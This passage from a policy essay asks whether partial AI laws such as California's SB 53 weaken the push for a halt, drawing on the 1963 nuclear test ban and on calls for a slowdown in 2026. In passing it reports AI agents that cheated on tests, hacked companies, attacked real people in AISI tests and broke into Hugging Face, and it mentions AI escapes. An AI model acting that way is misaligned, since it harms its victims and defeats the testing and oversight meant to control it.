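Public concern about nuclear war fell quickly after the 1963 test ban treaty. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), cites polls in which 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent in 1964. He thought the treaty had helped create an illusion that the risk had diminished. Lawrence Wittner, whose *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives the protest movement much of the credit for the treaty, also describes the movement's decline afterwards.

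This is probably the best historical evidence for the legitimation argument, but the treaty was only one of several causes. Boyer also pointed to the Vietnam War, which drew activists away, and to the comfort people took in deterrence theory. The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 may also have calmed some people before the treaty was signed.

It is also unclear whether a full ban was possible in 1963. Negotiators had failed to agree on inspections for secret underground tests. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. If the alternative was no treaty at all, the movement may have lost nothing but momentum by getting a partial one. The treaty also gave campaigners an amendment procedure to use later. In 1988 six governments invoked it to call for a conference on turning the treaty into a comprehensive ban. When the conference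 met in January 1991, the United States opposed the change and the attempt failed, but negotiations on a separate treaty began three years later.

Fallout made atmospheric testing frightening to the public, who read about radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. The partial treaty removed most of the fallout but left the arms race largely intact, so the danger became harder to see. A partial AI law could likewise make the danger harder to see if it prevented small, visible accidents while companies kept building more powerful systems. Good cybersecurity rules, for example, might stop AI agents from breaking into other companies' servers without making superintelligence any safer.

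Transparency laws should have the opposite effect. They do little to prevent accidents, but they can force companies to disclose them. Someone worried about a repeat of 1963 might prefer a law that requires incident reports to one that makes current models more pleasant and reliable. This makes SB 53's exemption for escapes that hurt nobody more serious than it looked.

### Have the state laws grown stronger?

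If partial laws are steps toward a halt, later ones should require more than earlier ones, but SB 53 required less than SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the three most significant frontier AI bills of that year all focused on transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 a "much weaker bill" and noted that Newsom's working group had left out any serious discussion of legal liability. The companies opposed SB 53 less publicly than SB 1047, but they still lobbied against it.

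But SB 1047 never became law. Among the laws that states have enacted, the later ones are somewhat stricter. New York set a shorter deadline for incident reports than California, and Illinois added outside audits. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have required audits nationwide, but it would also have preempted state laws. Someone who sees partial laws as stepping stones can reasonably cite this sequence.

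These laws all concern publication, reporting and auditing. They have become stricter in those areas, but none limits how powerful a model a company may train. Stricter audits might lead a legislature to conclude that companies cannot control their models, but none of the laws provides for a halt after a bad audit. SB 1047's rule against releasing an unreasonably dangerous model came closer to such a provision, but no enacted state law has revived it.

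The most detailed bill for a ban, which Alex Sobel introduced in Britain, also did not follow a partial law, because Britain has no frontier AI law. That may have helped him, since ministers could not claim that Parliament had already dealt with the problem, and he could criticise Labour for its unkept promise. But one country proves very little, and the main difference between Britain and California may be that ControlAI spent two years briefing British politicians.

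### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The biggest change in attitudes came in the second half of 2026, and it reached the AI companies. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to create a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in AI capabilities, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That month, Dario Amodei and the lawmakers who wrote the state AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked companies to slow down.

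People who made these calls mostly cited recent events. The state legislators pointed to AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes the debate inside OpenAI to a burst of progress, including the release of GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Burnham gave AISI and his conversations with AI company leaders as his reasons. It is hard to find anyone who said that SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act had persuaded them that development should slow.

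Some of the evidence did come from a partial measure, though. The British government created AISI to test frontier models rather than leave testing to the companies, and the institute's tests exposed agents that attacked real people and organisations. Without those tests, Burnham would have had one less reason for his warning. This is the clearest case since 2023 of a partial measure helping to move a government towards stronger language about AI. AISI did this by producing alarming information, and did not need the power to stop anyone.

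State disclosure laws seem to have played a smaller part. Hugging Face revealed the attack on its own systems before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. Later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic may have been partly due to their legal duties, but a company would have had strong reasons to disclose a break-in anyway once outsiders knew about it.

A slowdown is also much less than a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that they had held back development because of safety concerns, and both resumed work after adding safeguards. Hubinger might see this as a small version of the conditional pause he hoped for, while Stop AI could see it as companies deciding for themselves that a problem was solved.

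The White House Accord is the best recent example for the legitimation argument. It came less than three weeks after Amodei's appeal and does not mention slowing down. If politicians now point to it whenever somebody asks for a slowdown, Leahy and Miotti will have been right about this measure. It would be harder to show that the accord prevented a slowdown, because that requires some reason to think the White House would otherwise have imposed one.

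The evidence from SB 53 is thin but counts slightly against the legitimation argument. The law's author joined the request that companies slow down when the law was almost a year old, so passing it had not satisfied him. But he is the person one would least expect it to satisfy, and other legislators may quietly have concluded that California had done its part. The pessimist in the worked example could accept a fall of a sixth in the chance of a halt if the law raised the chance of survival without a halt by a full percentage point. A political effect that large might be detectable. If the law raised that chance of survival by only a tenth of a point, a fall in the chance of a halt too small for any poll to detect would cancel the benefit.
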